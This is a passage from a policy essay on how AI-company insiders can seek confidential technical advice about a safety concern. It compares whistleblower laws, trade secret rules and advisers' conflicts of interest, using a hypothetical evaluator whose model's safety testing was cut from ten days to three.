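| AIWI's staff | A general question with no confidential details | Messages they haven't deleted, and what they remember | With consent, or under a court order |
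| Expert found by AIWI | The same question | Their copies, and what they remember | Under a court order, though they may use what they learn in their research |
| Company ombuds | The facts, within the limits of the office's charter | Remaining notes and testimony, unless the court recognises a privilege | Imminent risk of serious harm, permission, self-defence, or a legal requirement |
| The insider's own lawyer | The facts needed for legal advice | Normally nothing from the conversation | To prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and in a few other cases such as self-defence |
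| Expert hired by that lawyer | The facts the lawyer needs explained | Normally nothing if *Kovel* applies, and otherwise everything | Only as the lawyer's instructions and the law allow |
| The company's lawyer | Anything, on the company's behalf | Whatever the company chooses not to protect | Whenever the company agrees, and they can tell management at any time |
| Friend | Whatever the insider risks telling them | Messages, and what they remember | Whenever they like, unless they have signed an agreement |

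## What the law protects when someone only asks for advice

Legal privilege can keep what an insider tells her lawyer out of court, but it doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her for consulting the lawyer. Whistleblower laws forbid some kinds of punishment, but they mostly protect people who report a problem. Most of these laws list who may receive the report, typically managers and public authorities, and hardly any include independent technical experts. An insider can therefore lack legal protection when she asks an expert whether a concern is worth taking to a regulator, even if she would be protected when she took it there.

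Most of these laws also require a reasonable belief. The belief may turn out to be wrong, but it has to be more than a vague suspicion. The evaluator in the invented case thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the shortened test missed a serious problem. She may have to consult an expert before she knows whether the law would protect her.

She can lower the risk by asking only a general question, as AIWI requires, because a question without company information doesn't break any promise of secrecy. But whistleblower laws protect people for disclosing information, and she wouldn't have disclosed any. If her manager found out and took her off the project, she might have no legal claim, even though she had done nothing wrong.

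| Law | Whom it protects | Who may hear the concern | Must the conduct seem illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Public agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No, if the danger is catastrophic |
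| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and some contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Public agencies, supervisors, senior officers | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Internal channels, authorities, and sometimes the public | Yes, or contrary to the purpose of the rules |
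| British Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | The employer, legal advisers, regulators, and others on stricter conditions | No |

### California

Most people who work on frontier models in the United States are in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as these workers' most important protection. The section covers employees who report a breach of any law or regulation to a public agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it.

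Section 1102.5 also applies when an employer punishes someone because it believes she has made such a report or may make one. This could help an insider whose company learns she has seen a lawyer and assumes she will go to the attorney general next. It would not help her if the company punished her only for talking to an outsider.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, added protection for some warnings about conduct that is still legal. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either a breach of the state's new rules for frontier developers or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. In both cases, the employee must have reasonable cause for her belief and must report to one of the listed recipients.

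Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear exactly who this includes. An earlier draft would have protected contractors too, but the final law refers only to employees.

The danger also has to be extreme. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. When SB 53 was a draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. An employee's report of that danger would probably still fall outside the final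 definition.

If the evaluator is an employee in California, she is very likely covered, since she tests models for safety. What she must show then depends on where the company promised ten days of testing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the ten days are in that framework, the shorter test may have broken the law, and she could report it to the compliance team or the attorney general without showing that the danger was catastrophic. If a manager only promised ten days in a meeting, she would have to argue that the release was catastrophically dangerous, and a short test is weak evidence of that.

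If she used the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, the developer would have to update her monthly on its investigation and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The release is a week away, so the update and the disclosure to leadership could both come after the launch. Neither California statute would cover her telling an outside expert about the three days.

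### New York and Illinois

Both states have passed laws on frontier AI, but an insider worried about a danger that breaks no law can look first to the states' older whistleblower statutes. New York's RAISE Act sets safety duties for large developers and seems to leave protecting their staff to the state's Labor Law. Section 740 of that law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide, recommends New York's approach because it doesn't limit how the danger might arise.

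Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception to a pattern of states protecting only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is an exception too. LawAI points out that Illinois's general statute protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. An insider there would need a lawyer to check whether SB 315, the state's new AI law, adds any protection, but she doesn't need SB 315 to be protected when she reports a serious danger that is legal.

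If her company had broken no rule, the evaluator could therefore escalate more safely in either state than in California. But neither statute would give her added protection for consulting an outside expert, because both protect only reports to public bodies or to people inside the company.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI staff the same basic protection in every state. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for reporting a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won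 would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and her legal costs.

The bill again protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it probably wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative future harms. An adviser found through AIWI is much more like a watchdog group than a regulator.

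The original bill already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version of the proposal with extending protection to them. It does not cover people whom the developer doesn't pay, so Labenz, who tested GPT-4 without pay, would have had no protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem for staff of outside testing organisations, which may test a model under an unpaid partnership.

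Congress made a similar mistake in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to two senators cited by Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

The federal bill was not law in early December 2026, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists it at the committee stage. The nearly identical June amendment to the defence bill has a better chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year. But as of 17 November, senators were still hoping to pass this year's bill in the last weeks of the session (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Insiders cannot rely on the amendment until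 the defence bill becomes law with the amendment included.

A third proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues criticized all three proposals for helping only people who have already spoken, and not a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

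Someone who is still deciding often fears a lawsuit more than dismissal. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing company information, and sometimes non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit terms.

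According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on the Washington Post, Google DeepMind researchers were petitioning the company in November 2026 to release them from contracts with a similar term, which forbids criticism even after they leave. Google said it did not plan to enforce the term against former staff. One employee said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google has begun to leave the term out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

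There is evidence for that view. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. According to the report, sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Still, if Google dropped only the ban on criticism, a DeepMind evaluator could call a release reckless but could not tell an expert how long the tests had lasted.

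Several whistleblower laws override such agreements, but only for the reports they protect. The federal bill would make any waiver of its rights unenforceable, and SB 53, as FindLaw reproduces it, restricts developers' contracts with covered employees. An agreement can still bar the evaluator from describing the test to a professor, even if it can't stop her from going to the attorney general.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the company takes reasonable care to protect. Someone who wrongfully discloses one can be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016 a federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

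If the evaluator suspects that the shorter test broke SB 53, she could show her lawyer the test plan under this provision. If she thinks the release is dangerous but legal, the provision doesn't cover disclosures even to her lawyer. It never covers disclosures she makes directly to an expert, however discreet, because the expert is neither an official nor an attorney.

The text also leaves it unclear whether her lawyer may share the secret with an expert. The *Kovel* rule can stop a court from forcing that expert to talk, but it doesn't settle whether sharing the secret was lawful. A careful lawyer would therefore withhold the test plan and ask the expert a question that reveals as little of it as possible.

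The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so the company could still sue for breach of contract. A competitor would gain little from learning that a test took three days, so the number is probably not a trade secret, but the evaluator's contract almost certainly treats it as confidential. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers. She couldn't know in advance whether a court would do the same for someone who had only asked for advice.

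### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 provides for advice before someone reports. Member states must make free, independent information and advice available to the public, covering how to report, what remedies exist and how the law protects against retaliation. In the Netherlands, the House for Whistleblowers gives this advice. The Directive also protects "facilitators", typically colleagues or union representatives, who help someone report in a work-related context and whose help should be confidential.

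Neither provision quite covers a third opinion. States must offer advice about procedures and rights, but an official adviser need not know anything about testing models. Protection against retaliation covers people who report or go public, and those who help them. If the evaluator described the test to an expert and then dropped the matter, she would not become a reporting person. An expert from outside her workplace might not count as a facilitator either.

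The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, had already opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office. Koch and his co-author Abra Ganz describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. Koch advised the office while it was drafting the policy.

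An evaluator working in Paris would be protected whether she was an employee, a contractor or a volunteer, so Labenz would have been better off there than under the American bill. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. If she had reasonable grounds to believe that three days fell short of that standard, she could tell the AI Office. Neither her contract nor trade secret law could be used against her, provided she reasonably believed she had to reveal the information to expose the breach. A broken promise to the testing team would not be enough by itself.

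She would then have to judge whether three days met a technical standard that hardly any court has considered, which is the question she wanted to ask an expert. She also would not get an answer through the tool in time, since the Directive, according to Ganz and Koch, allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

### Britain

British law comes closest to protecting a consultation. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure "in the course of obtaining legal advice". Her employer may not dismiss her or treat her badly for it, and any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent the disclosure is void. The disclosure can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. The Act also covers many contractors and agency staff.

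If the evaluator worked in London, she could tell a solicitor about the three days, the ten days and the release date. She wouldn't have to raise the matter with her employer first, or show that choosing the solicitor was reasonable. The conversation would still be protected if she then decided to do nothing.

The rule protects a worker only if she reasonably believes that what she discloses is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed problems, such as a likely danger to health. A tribunal might accept that a 10 percent chance of a serious fault is a danger, or might decide that she was only speculating. She also has to convey facts, and a general question about how long tests should last would probably not count as a disclosure. So in Britain, unlike under AIWI's rules, she is better off being specific, as long as she is talking to a lawyer.

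The second limit is that the protection covers only legal advice. Telling a technical expert is protected only under the stricter conditions for other recipients. The worker must believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The evaluator has told nobody, so she would have trouble meeting these conditions. She could argue that talking to an expert who helped her solicitor was part of obtaining legal advice, but it would be unwise to rely on that without asking the solicitor first.

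### When the company sells shares

If an AI company sells shares to the public, Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that this protection also covers employees of a listed company's contractors, which could help staff at outside testing organisations. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise.

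Neither law covers dangerous releases as such. The evaluator would have to connect the short test to something the company had told investors. If its share prospectus stated that every final model gets ten days of safety testing, she might have a case. OpenAI staff made a similar argument in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024, claiming that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, point out that, perversely, staff at a company that made no safety promises would have no such claim, however dangerous its models were.

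The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is more useful to someone who hasn't yet spoken. It forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against the agreement itself, even if the company hasn't used it to silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, but Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the agency had since given them less emphasis. The rule protects only communication with the SEC and doesn't permit anyone to show company records to an outside expert.

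If an adviser learns that a listed company may have to withdraw its main product, and investors don't know, the adviser may hold inside information. Selling the company's shares could then be a crime, particularly if the adviser promised to keep the consultation confidential.

The insider is safer, at least in the United States, because of a case that somewhat resembles a third opinion. In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of an insurance company called Equity Funding, told the financial analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was committing an enormous fraud and asked him to verify it. Dirks investigated, and some of his clients sold their shares before the public found out. The SEC censured Dirks, but the Supreme Court cleared him in 1983, reasoning that Secrist had wanted to expose a fraud and had gained nothing personally.

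In the US, an insider who seeks advice with nothing to gain should not be guilty of passing on an illegal tip. EU rules are stricter because they forbid people to disclose inside information outside the normal course of their work, even if they gain nothing from it. In either place, an adviser who hears details about a listed company should agree not to repeat them or trade its shares. Asking a general question about test length without naming the company avoids the problem.

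### Proposals to close the gap

Most reform proposals would make reporting safer. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to drop the phrase about failing to "appropriately respond", because an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. They would ban agreements that impede reports, as Rule 21F-17 does, and fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. They also want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

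The financial stakes explain some of these requests. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Existing laws don't clearly state whether someone who wins a retaliation case gets lost equity back. Foreign staff who lose their job can also lose their right to stay in the country, so Ganz and Koch propose letting them remain temporarily while they pursue a credible claim.

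Two of their recommendations would help someone who has only asked for advice. The first would protect people whose employer thinks they are, or will become, whistleblowers. If the evaluator's company removed her because it had heard about her question and feared a report, she would have a claim even if she had never intended to report anything. The second would protect anyone who helps or tries to help a whistleblower. That could include an adviser, though it is doubtful that this protection would apply if the insider never reported anything.

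Neither recommendation gives her permission to share facts with an expert. The guide recommends people inside the company and public authorities as recipients. It advises against protecting public disclosure in the United States because there is no precedent. But in the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, proposed such protection for urgent dangers and for cases where reporting has failed. Koch's guide oddly leaves out consultation, even though he runs the one established third-opinion service.

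A legislature could forbid employers from punishing someone for consulting an independent adviser in confidence about whether or how to report a danger, as long as she reveals no more than the adviser needs. Britain already has a similar rule for legal advice, and American lawyers have one for questions about their own duties.

The main objection to such a law is that it would expose trade secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and lawfully learn how the competitor's models work. Making dangerous capabilities public could also help criminals or foreign governments copy them.

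Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers rarely need to reveal a trade secret. The finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be a trade secret, though a training technique may be. When a secret is necessary as evidence, whistleblowers can give it to the authorities in private, and there are few known cases of them revealing trade secrets. This is a good answer for reports to officials, who don't build competing models, but it is weaker for technical advisers. The people who understand a frontier model best often work on similar ones, and they can't unlearn a useful technique.

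A narrower reform would meet most of the objection. Congress could extend the existing trade secret immunity to cover disclosures to experts hired by an insider's lawyer, and disclosures about substantial and specific dangers as well as suspected breaches of law. It could exclude experts who work for a competitor and require the others to sign confidentiality terms. It would also have to bar contract claims over the same disclosures, or companies would sue under the insider's confidentiality agreement. The evaluator's lawyer could then show the test plan to someone able to judge it, even if the company had broken no law.

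## Conflicts of interest among advisers

Keeping a competitor's employees away from the test plan would exclude one obviously interested group. Most of the other people who know enough about frontier models to advise an insider also have some stake in the answer. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bend an adviser's judgement, whether or not it actually does. Five kinds matter here:

- **Money:** the adviser's income or savings depend on the company, a rival or the outcome of the case.
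- **Access:** the adviser needs the company's permission to see its models, data or staff.
- **Career:** the adviser hopes for a job at the company or could lose one.
- **Friendship:** the adviser would be judging the work of people they like, or have fallen out with.
- **Cause:** the adviser wants AI to develop faster, slower or under different rules, and the insider's story could help or hurt.

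An adviser who has never taken money from the company can still have any of the other four conflicts of interest. Because the field is so small, nearly everyone in it has at least one, and an insider needs to know which way each is likely to bias the advice.

### Which way the advice leans

| Adviser | Main ties | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Company ombuds | Money, career | Keep the concern inside the company |
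| Former employee with shares | Money, friendship | Reassure, unless they left on bad terms |
| Academic with company funding | Money, access | Reassure |
| Employee of a rival | Money, career | Alarm, unless the rival tests just as briefly |
| Lawyer paid from awards | Money | Report, if a regulator might pay |
| Government official | Career, cause | Follow the government's policy on AI |
| Advocacy group | Cause | Alarm and publicity |

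An ombuds won't usually judge whether three days of testing is enough, so their tie to the company would instead affect which options they mention first. An academic can have reasons to favor either side. The company may pay for their research and lend them models, but someone who studies AI risk also gets more attention when a risk turns out to be real.

The tie that looks largest on paper may not be the one that most affects an adviser's judgment. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in shares, and there is a 1 percent chance that their honest advice leads to a scandal that cuts the share price by 5 percent. Honest advice would cost them $1,000 on average, and few people would lie to avoid that loss. Friendship could easily matter more, for example if they trained the manager who shortened the test in question. But money can also influence advisers who never calculate what they might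 lose, because a person whose savings are in a company has had years of reasons to think well of it.

An adviser who works for a rival company benefits if the launch is delayed. But if the rival also allows three days for testing final versions, the adviser can't call that schedule reckless without condemning their own colleagues. The evaluator in the hypothetical case doesn't know how the rival tests its models, so she can't tell whether the advice is biased toward delay or release.

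A lawyer who works for a share of a whistleblower award earns nothing by advising a client to wait. If the SEC collected a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, and a lawyer who took a third would get up to $2 million. Such a lawyer has a reason to look for signs in the evaluator's account that investors were misled, and to lose interest if there are none, however dangerous the model is. The organisations that AIWI lists on its legal-fees page offer free, privileged consultations before any disclosure, so the award doesn't influence the decision.

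### How METR and Apollo Research are paid

Outside testing organisations understand the evidence best. Someone at METR or Apollo Research who has tested unreleased models could probably tell the evaluator within minutes what a team can do in three days. METR and Apollo have handled financial ties to AI companies in opposite ways.

METR relies on donations, though a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, so Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments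 from the companies it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

Advisers whose organization is funded by donations can still have a career interest in the AI industry. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. Some of those people may later want a job at an AI company.

Advisers funded by donations still need access from AI companies, and METR has been frank about this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. The companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

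METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve this report, although they had that right for some earlier ones.

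METR has published criticism despite that dependence, which Labenz says OpenAI staff alluded to in 2022. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to reveal this.

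METR's reliance on companies for access therefore seems to influence which details it leaves out more than what it concludes. But the public sees only the assessments that companies let METR finish. If a company had used its right to leave the spring exercise silently, perhaps because it disliked the conclusions METR was moving toward, nobody outside would know.

### Whether staff could confide in them

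For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In both cases, the employees were providing evidence for METR's work with Anthropic's agreement. METR's accounts don't describe any of them as seeking advice, or mention a promise to keep what they said from Anthropic. Apollo's published norms don't cover interviews with staff.

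METR's confidentiality rules mainly protect the companies. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, codenames for unreleased models, and a rule against commenting on developers based on non-public information. The rules do not promise confidentiality to an employee who wants to keep something from her employer.

Suppose the evaluator asked for advice from a METR researcher who was testing her company's model. The researcher might know exactly how much the final version had changed but not be free to tell her. A METR colleague outside that project would know no more about the model than a professor would.

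She would also put METR in a difficult position. If METR then asked the company how long it had tested the final version, the company might guess that one of the five people who knew had talked. If METR didn't ask, it would publish an assessment it had reason to doubt.

METR could avoid much of this by routinely interviewing everyone on the testing team in private and asking each person how long the final tests had lasted. The evaluator could then answer truthfully with the company's permission, and being interviewed would give managers no reason to suspect her. For this to work, METR would have to choose whom it interviews, and the company would have to promise not to ask who said what. She would still be giving evidence rather than getting advice, but her concern would reach someone competent to judge it.

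### The White House accord and government evaluators

The White House accord could bring more outsiders into AI companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

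The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to face independent quality reviews. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter entry rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026)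 is by another auditor who wants rules for the profession and might benefit in the same way. Still, the gap they describe is plain from the accord's terms.

Staff would be unwise to confide in these auditors as things stand. The company chooses the auditor, who reports to the board committee, so an employee who tells the auditor about a shortened test has in effect escalated the concern. The accord's four layers include no private channel for staff. California's SB 53 may not list outside auditors among its recipients, so the evaluator might have less protection telling the auditor than telling her manager. The auditor would be more useful to her once she had decided to escalate, because the board committee could ask for the test records.

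The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These officials wouldn't need to please the company to keep their access or pay. Some might still hope to work there later, and people who share an office for a year tend to become friends. They might also serve a government that strongly wants its AI industry to win, or an agency that wants more power over it.

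Telling such an official about the three days would probably count as reporting to a public authority. If the evaluator met the law's conditions, she could therefore have better legal protection than with any other technical adviser, but the official might act on what she said. She could more safely ask how long the government expects final tests to last, as anyone on a testing team might. Congress could make this easier by letting these officials answer general questions without opening a case.

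### AIWI as adviser and campaigner

AIWI doesn't need any company's permission to do its work. It says Third Opinion has no association with an AI company, a government or any other organisation that would create a conflict of interest. Third Opinion's experts must not work for, or be meaningfully involved with, an organisation related to the insider's employer. Taken literally, this rule might allow an expert who works for a rival company, though none of AIWI's examples does.

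The AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) funding is harder to judge. Neither its Third Opinion page nor its About page names donors or gives sums. Labenz has given it money, but an insider can't tell whether most of the budget comes from people who want AI development to slow down. AIWI would be in a stronger position to ask companies for openness if it published the names of its own donors.

The cause behind Third Opinion is easier to see, from its campaign and from Koch's proposals for whistleblower laws. On 12 October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Koch and two co-authors argued in Fortune that the company had policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. An OpenAI employee who wrote to Third Opinion the next day might reasonably have wondered whether the people reading her question hoped the answer would be bad for OpenAI, and one who was fond of the company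 might not have written at all.

Any leaning towards alarm at AIWI could affect which experts it approaches and how readily it suggests a lawyer afterwards, but there are good reasons not to make too much of this. Outside experts, not AIWI's staff, answer the questions. AIWI campaigns for reporting procedures and legal protection, and the case for those doesn't depend on any particular model being dangerous. AIWI also says that it is not the companies' enemy and shares their interest in preventing leaks about concerns that turn out to be unfounded. It would lose credibility if its users kept raising false alarms.

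How the employer views AIWI may matter more to an insider than AIWI's own opinion of the employer. According to Transformer, the cease-and-desist letter from one AI company came after AIWI had contacted the company and asked its employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. Koch said he had offered the company help before and after the campaign began, and that AIWI was comfortable with its legal position. Because the company is unnamed, its side of the story is missing.

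The letter was about the campaign, and nothing suggests that the company objected to confidential advice. But a manager who knows AIWI mainly from a legal dispute is unlikely to make that distinction if they learn that an employee asked it a question.

Koch withheld that company's name because he wanted to keep working with it, so AIWI also has a mild conflict of interest over access. Employees there would surely have wanted to know about the threat before they contacted AIWI.

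### Reducing the conflicts

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it is awkward for a service that hides its experts' names by default. AIWI could describe each expert's ties without naming the expert, for example that the expert has received research money from a frontier developer in the past two years or has signed open letters calling for a pause. The insider would still have to guess how much to discount the expert's answer.

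Recusal, which Apollo uses for financial interests, removes the tie instead of only revealing it, but it creates a shortage of experts. Suppose 30 people could answer the evaluator's question, and each of five large developers has ties to a fifth of them, independently of the others. If AIWI knew her employer, it could exclude only that company's contacts and keep 24 experts. Because it doesn't, it has to exclude the contacts of all five, which leaves about ten. She could instead name three developers to avoid, including her own, which would leave about 15 experts without revealing where she works.

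The insider's veto over who sees her question is useful if she knows the field and can spot a tie that AIWI has missed. It is risky if she uses it to exclude experts who might disagree with her, so she should reject experts only for their ties.

Consulting advisers with opposite ties sounds like a neat solution, but it works less well than it sounds. Suppose a campaigner calls 95 percent of serious concerns serious, but also 60 percent of harmless ones. A former employee with shares says "serious" in only 40 percent of serious cases and 5 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are otherwise independent and the evaluator starts at 10 percent, their answers would change her estimate as follows:

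| Campaigner | Former employee with shares | Chance that the concern is serious |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious" | "Serious" | 58% |
| "Serious" | "Not serious" | 10% |
| "Not serious" | "Serious" | 10% |
| "Not serious" | "Not serious" | 1% |

In 57 percent of cases, each adviser would say what their ties predict, leaving her estimate unchanged. One adviser without a strong leaning, like the expert in the earlier example, would always move her estimate, to either 31 or 3 percent. If she can find only partisans, she should give the most weight to advice that goes against the adviser's ties. Alarm from the shareholder would raise her estimate to 47 percent, compared with only 15 percent if it came from the campaigner.

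The remaining remedies are up to the organisations. AIWI could separate its advice from its campaigning, as Dutch law separates advice from investigation. The people who handle questions would then do no lobbying, and the campaigners would see only yearly totals. This would strain a team of ten that includes volunteers. The campaign would also lose some knowledge, because the people who hear insiders' problems know best what the law should fix. An easier first step would be for Koch, who leads both, to stay out of individual questions.

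Pooled funding would make advisers less financially dependent on any one developer. If six developers each paid a sixth of the cost of an advice service, none of them could close it alone by leaving. But all six would welcome advice that short final tests are normal, and they might leave together after a few unwelcome opinions. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though whoever set the levy would have some power over the service. Donations from many sources, which METR relies on, remove the need for company money, but the donors may all support the same cause.

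None of these reforms will be in place before the evaluator's model is released. She can, however, choose a lawyer who has no share in an award, and she can have AIWI ask each technical expert about ties to developers and to campaigns, which should take one extra message. She can also ask the experts for reasons instead of a verdict, such as a list of the later changes that make older test results unreliable instead of an answer to "Is three days enough?" An expert who wants to reassure or alarm her can easily slant a verdict, but a list is harder to slant because she can compare it with the other experts' lists and with what her company changed.

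## Chain of command and consulting outsiders

Even if an adviser has no conflict of interest, an employer may ask why the employee didn't go to her manager first. Most organisations expect employees to raise concerns through a chain of command, from manager to executives to board. The good reasons for this apply much more strongly to publicly accusing a company than to asking an outsider a question.

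### Why go inside first

The usual argument has four premises:

- **Loyalty:** employees owe their employer and colleagues a chance to explain or correct a mistake before outsiders hear of it.
- **Information:** the people in charge usually know more about the whole situation than any one employee.
- **Correction:** managers can fix a real problem faster than a regulator or a journalist can, and a mistaken report does little damage inside the company.
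- **Secrecy:** a concern that stays inside can't reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details.

If all four hold, an employee should raise a concern internally first and go outside only if that fails. The argument also assumes, though people seldom say so, that the internal route is open, reasonably safe and fast enough.

The argument fits the evaluator in the hypothetical case, who knows only that a test planned for ten days lasted three. Someone in the company knows how much the model had changed, and she might settle her doubt by talking to that person once, without accusing anyone or revealing anything.

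The loyalty premise is the most disputed. The business ethicist Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that companies are not proper objects of loyalty, because loyalty belongs in relationships where people make sacrifices for one another, and a company exists to make money. An AI employee might also feel more loyal to the company's stated mission than to its managers. OpenAI's charter puts its duty to humanity first, so an employee who warned outsiders could claim to be acting loyally. But a company could hardly function if every employee acted on her own reading of its mission, and she can owe something to her colleagues even if she owes the company nothing. For example, a colleague who shortened a test deserves a chance to explain why before anyone calls the decision reckless.

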